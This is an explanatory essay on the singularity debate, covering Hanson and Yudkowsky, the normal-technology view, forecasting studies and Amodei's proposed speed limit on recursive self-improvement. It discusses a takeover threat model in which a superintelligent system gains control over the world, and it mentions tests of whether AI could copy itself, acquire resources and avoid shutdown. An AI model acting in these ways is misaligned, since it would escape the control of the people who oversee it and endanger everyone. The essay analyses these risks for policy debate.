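Talk of a singularity may also make one more or less likely. Astronomers can't move a comet by predicting its path, but investors who believe Altman may pay for more chips, which would speed up AI development. Governments that believe him may decide to slow that development down.

### Does it matter who profits?

The people who say the singularity has begun often have much to gain from it. Advocates can reply that a commercial motive is no evidence against the argument itself. Good published his version in 1965, when there was no AI industry to promote, and Chalmers, a university philosopher, later set it out premise by premise.

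Motives don't predict people's opinions very well either. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips an AI boom requires, but according to The Week he recently dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Sceptics can have incentives too, and deBoer tells ambitious young journalists that they can make a career of doubting AI.

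A speaker's interests matter most when the speaker offers only an assertion. Readers can check Chalmers's premises for themselves, but they have little evidence beyond Altman's word that this is "the moment", and his company has a lot to gain if investors believe it.

Reading the singularity as a metaphor explains well how Altman, Musk and Hassabis could use the same word in their 2026 announcements without agreeing on what had happened. It also helps explain why the idea survives its missed dates, since a metaphor has no deadline. But it gives no reason to dismiss the measurements, because none of them depend on the word. Dropping the word wouldn't change whether the total elasticity E in Cunningham and colleagues' model is above or below 1, or whether Anthropic's pace doubles again.

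## Where exactly do critics and advocates disagree?

People who agree on what "singularity" means can still disagree about whether one is coming, because they trust different kinds of evidence. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson showed this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, later collected as a book. Both expected the future to differ from the recent past, but Hanson wanted to predict it from past growth rates, and Yudkowsky from what would be different about thinking machines.

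### Growth rates or mechanisms

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says that world economic output doubled about every 900 years for most of the last several thousand years, and that within a few centuries the doubling time fell to about 15 years. He thinks the Industrial Revolution was a "singularity" and the start of farming an earlier one. According to Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he puts the jump in the growth rate at about 250-fold for farming and 60-fold for industry.

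Hanson calculates that if the next jump is as large, the economy will soon double every week to every month. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months, which is slower but almost as strange. If the change is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy will double annually within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. The Foresight Institute writer found this "a bit hard to swallow".

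Hanson's trust in history mainly affects who he thinks will drive the change, and doesn't make him cautious. Past jumps involved whole economies, so he expects many firms to improve one another's tools rather than a single machine to race ahead. The opening post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book describes cycles, an ordinary source of growth, in which tool A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and so on back to A. The post's title is a question about whether an investor should fund a company that claims to have an unusually good cycle.

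The same history supports other predictions. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of economic output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and more than 20. Hanson sees long steady periods separated by jumps. Others could see continuous acceleration toward infinity or, if they looked only at the years since 1975, a slowdown. The data don't show which period is representative, and two jumps are a small sample.

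In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky doubts that a trend will continue at the same rate when its cause changes. He imagines researchers who think a million times faster than people, and so do ten million years' worth of thinking in ten years. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every eighteen months, their chips would be only a hundred times faster after those ten years. He finds this absurd, because the law describes what engineers with ordinary human brains achieved. He calls his method "weak" because he uses it to predict only that progress will speed up greatly, without giving a date or growth rate.

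Hanson replied, in the discussion of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, that anyone can dismiss a historical comparison as a surface similarity. He said that people who reason from the details of a case usually predict no better than people who look at similar cases, because reasoning from details invites bias. Yudkowsky answers in *The Outside View's Domain* that comparisons get less reliable as the cases get more different. If you have watched many people sleep, you can guess how long the next person will sleep, but you should be less sure about a cat. One of his characters objects that every manager of a late software project will claim that their project is too different to compare with others, and another replies that such managers are fools.

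Hanson's preference for forecasting from historical data doesn't tell us how to recognise a technology that really is different from earlier ones. Yudkowsky has a good reason to think AI is different, since no earlier technology did research. But he can't use his method to estimate how much AI would speed up progress, because it doesn't show how much the pace of factories and experiments would hold back AI systems that think so fast. Later economists have partly combined the two approaches. They take from Yudkowsky the feedback loop in which AI does research that improves AI, and estimate its strength from historical data, as Hanson would want.

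### Is AI a normal technology?

Many of today's critics compare AI with electricity or the internet. The best-known version is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their sense, a "normal" technology can still be important, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at a pace that people and institutions can influence.

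"AI as Normal Technology" separates three activities that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into applications, and people and organisations adopt the applications. For example, factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. An AI company might release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use one has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

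This is a strong argument against inferring from a benchmark score that the economy is about to grow explosively. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion, because that depends on how quickly AI companies adopt their own models. These companies have the expertise and a large incentive to do so, and they face few of the rules that slow adoption in hospitals.

Even in the rest of the economy, slow averages can hide fast changes. Noahpinion, citing studies of electrification and computerised machinery, notes that a technology usually does little until it is useful enough to be worth adopting. Productivity there then rises very quickly, but briefly. If thousands of workplaces pass this point in different years, each changes suddenly while national statistics show gradual growth. The national statistics would show a sudden change only if AI became useful enough for most workplaces at about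 the same time.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI 2027 team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it becomes much more capable, but that "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do nearly everything the best human experts can, would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They wrote that nobody yet knows how to ensure AI has the goals its makers intend, so people shouldn't let it make important decisions or run critical systems. They also wanted more transparency from AI companies and thought governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

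They still disagree about how soon such AI might arrive, and therefore about how much of today's policy should concern it. Both sides accept some version of the claim that normal rules would stop applying if AI reached this level, but they dispute whether it will. This disagreement is much smaller than their titles suggest, although it could still greatly change how a government spends its money. They wrote the statement a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is evidence on this question.

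### Why arguing didn't help much

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI would move closer together if they argued properly. It brought together 22 people for eight weeks. The "concerned" group consisted of specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100:

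| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the other side's arguments. The study's questions were about catastrophe, not the singularity, but much of the disagreement was about how fast AI would change the world.

The remaining gap came from different expectations about the longer run and different views of how the world generally works. The sceptics thought that big changes tend to come slowly and that people adapt to them. The participants understood one another's arguments, and the two groups didn't differ much in what they expected by 2030. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, their medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

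The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one.

Arithmetic shows why the gap is hard to close. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Someone who starts with a 0.12% probability that AI is dangerous should move to about 1.2%, and someone who starts at 20% should move to about 71%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

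This study is now dated because it took place when AI models could barely work on their own. The institute's later panel surveys repeat their questions but don't have opponents debate each other. Between two of these surveys, nine months apart, superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts did. Events seem to have changed at least some sceptics' views more than eight weeks of discussion did, though the people and the questions were different.

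### Neither side is one camp

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the field into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. It then splits each camp by how certain its members are.

Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak sceptics are willing to make long-term forecasts but expect growth to level off. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-term forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

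Moderate critics and advocates have more in common with each other than with people on their own side who hold stronger views. Theodore Modis, a weak sceptic whose data Kurzweil used, has argued for years that Kurzweil's exponential curves are the early parts of S-curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curves will flatten. Acemoglu would reject both men's methods.

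Neither type of curve has a good record. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%. The historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based partly on coal production, and later predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini think critics and advocates disagree about three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep outpacing the obstacles to it. They are too pessimistic about the third, because researchers can measure how much effort each improvement in AI takes, though not yet well. The first question also matters less than it seems, because Chalmers's argument can do without the concept of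 intelligence.

Some critics cite the finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and say transformationalists would expect it to double. But self-improvement doesn't require research productivity to double. Chips kept improving exponentially even though the productivity of chip research was halving in less than 13 years.

Their warning about the burden of argument is fairer. Someone who claims that a singularity is certain has to be right about all three questions. Believing the claim can also help make it come true, because companies and governments that think AI will inevitably transform the world will race to control it. But this burden falls mainly on strong transformationalists. Giving a singularity a 10% chance is much easier to defend.

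### Which step fails?

Advocates and critics can often locate their disagreement by breaking the scenario into steps. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) does this for a takeoff that leads to catastrophe within weeks. A superintelligent system must exist, have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, and quickly turn that knowledge into control over the world. Its knowledge and control must be enough to cause a catastrophe, and someone or something must soon misuse them.

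Luuk doubts that a superintelligent system could quickly acquire new knowledge about the physical world, because an experiment takes just as long however clever the experimenter is. In Luuk's model, intelligence only helps a system choose which idea to test. An ordinary system deliberately picks a good idea 10% of the time and a superintelligent one 90% of the time; otherwise, both guess. If one idea in ten is good, their success rates are 19% and 91%, so the superintelligence finds good ideas 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas get rarer, this advantage approaches a limit of nine times. In the simulations, even a system that always chose the best idea took 902 units of time when most tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when most were digital.

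The ceiling follows from the model's assumptions, which leave out the possibility that a very intelligent system might invent quicker tests, run thousands at once or learn more from each result. Luuk accepts that trial and error is much faster in purely digital work. Since AI research is mostly digital, the argument casts more doubt on sudden breakthroughs in biology or engineering than on a burst of progress in AI.

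The table sets out the main disputes in this way. Many people hold a mixture of the two positions.

| Dispute | Advocates | Critics | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Several years of AI progress in one year is enough to matter | The hypothesis means machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people | No observation can, but both sides could agree on a measure and a threshold in advance |
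| Comparison class | AI that does research has no real precedent | Electricity, computers and the internet are the best guides | Which approach better predicts AI progress and adoption over the next two or three years |
| Burden of proof | Critics must explain why huge numbers of automated researchers would add little | Advocates must explain why growth would keep accelerating when it usually slows | A second doubling of the pace of progress, or a return to the old pace |
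| Strength of returns | Better AI helps research more than harder problems slow it down | Ideas and experiments get costly faster than AI improves | Whether progress keeps speeding up at a company whose staff and chips have stopped growing |
| Speed of adoption | AI can replace workers quickly once it is good and cheap enough | Organisations, laws and habits take decades to change | The time between AI first doing a job reliably and most employers using it for that job |

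The dispute about returns matters most for whether AI research could explode, and the dispute about adoption matters most for whether the economy could. Someone can agree with the advocates about returns and with the critics about adoption.

### What should people do in the meantime?

Thorstad thinks the growth that the hypothesis requires is very unlikely, so he wants policymakers and donors to give the hypothesis less weight. His example is windfall clauses, under which AI companies would promise to share profits above a certain level. If an intelligence explosion were coming, a few companies might soon control most of the economy, and such clauses would be among the most urgent policies in the world. He thinks they are worth having even without an explosion, but less urgent.

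He also thinks the best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction is much harder to make if AI improves slowly. In that argument, one AI system becomes superintelligent so quickly that nobody can compete with it. With slower progress, rivals and governments have time to react, and advocates have to show how a less powerful system could end humanity. That is much harder than showing that it could hack a bank or cause a financial crisis.

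These are good points, but his case for waiting is weaker. He suggests that if the danger is distant, later generations will be richer and better informed, and today's safety research may not apply to their machines. But how fast an explosion would be is a separate question from when powerful AI will arrive. Someone can expect AI to improve at a steady pace and still expect it to become dangerous within ten years.

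Noah Smith makes the strongest form of this argument in Noahpinion. He expects steady progress to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, which would create many of the same problems people fear from an intelligence explosion. If he is right, refuting the singularity hypothesis gives policymakers much less reason to relax than Thorstad thinks.

Smith is equally doubtful that slowing AI down would prevent an explosion. He argues that if an explosion starts at some level of ability, AI will eventually reach that level, and halving the pace would only move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks a slower pace might help safety researchers keep up if AI improves steadily, but an explosion would leave them behind at once. He also thinks nobody could organise a complete halt.

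Two to five years is a long time in a field that changes this fast, provided people use it well. A slowdown can also cut the pace by more than half. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

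Such a wait would have the most effect in the case that worries Smith. Suppose each generation of AI builds the next in half the time the last one took: 12 months, then 6, then 3. In theory, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. With a three-month wait after each, the intervals are 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, and they never fall below three. Ten generations then take four and a half years instead of two. Improvement could still be very fast, but it couldn't become infinite, and testers would always have three months with each new model.

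In practice the delay would be smaller, because a company could keep using its older models during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day rule would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They are also uncertain, and the AI Futures Project's forecasting model had badly failed to predict the acceleration that METR found in November.

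Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland expects that keeping this wait throughout a takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland's model suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

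Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Anthropic chose the original date, will decide when to start training, and decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Amodei has also proposed putting independent evaluators inside the company, which could help, but only if they have enough access to see how staff use each model.

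People who fear an explosion also disagree about whether a speed limit is enough. Amodei thinks a pause would be impossible to achieve and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead. The blogger thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain his claim that AI can be safe, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that every country joined. Amodei's answer would show how much of his objection is about China.

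Critics who don't expect an intelligence explosion have less reason to oppose a waiting period than to oppose a pause. If AI contributes little to AI research, a company loses little by waiting three months to use its newest model for it. The wait holds a company back significantly only if new models greatly speed up research, which is when the people responsible for testing them would most need the time.
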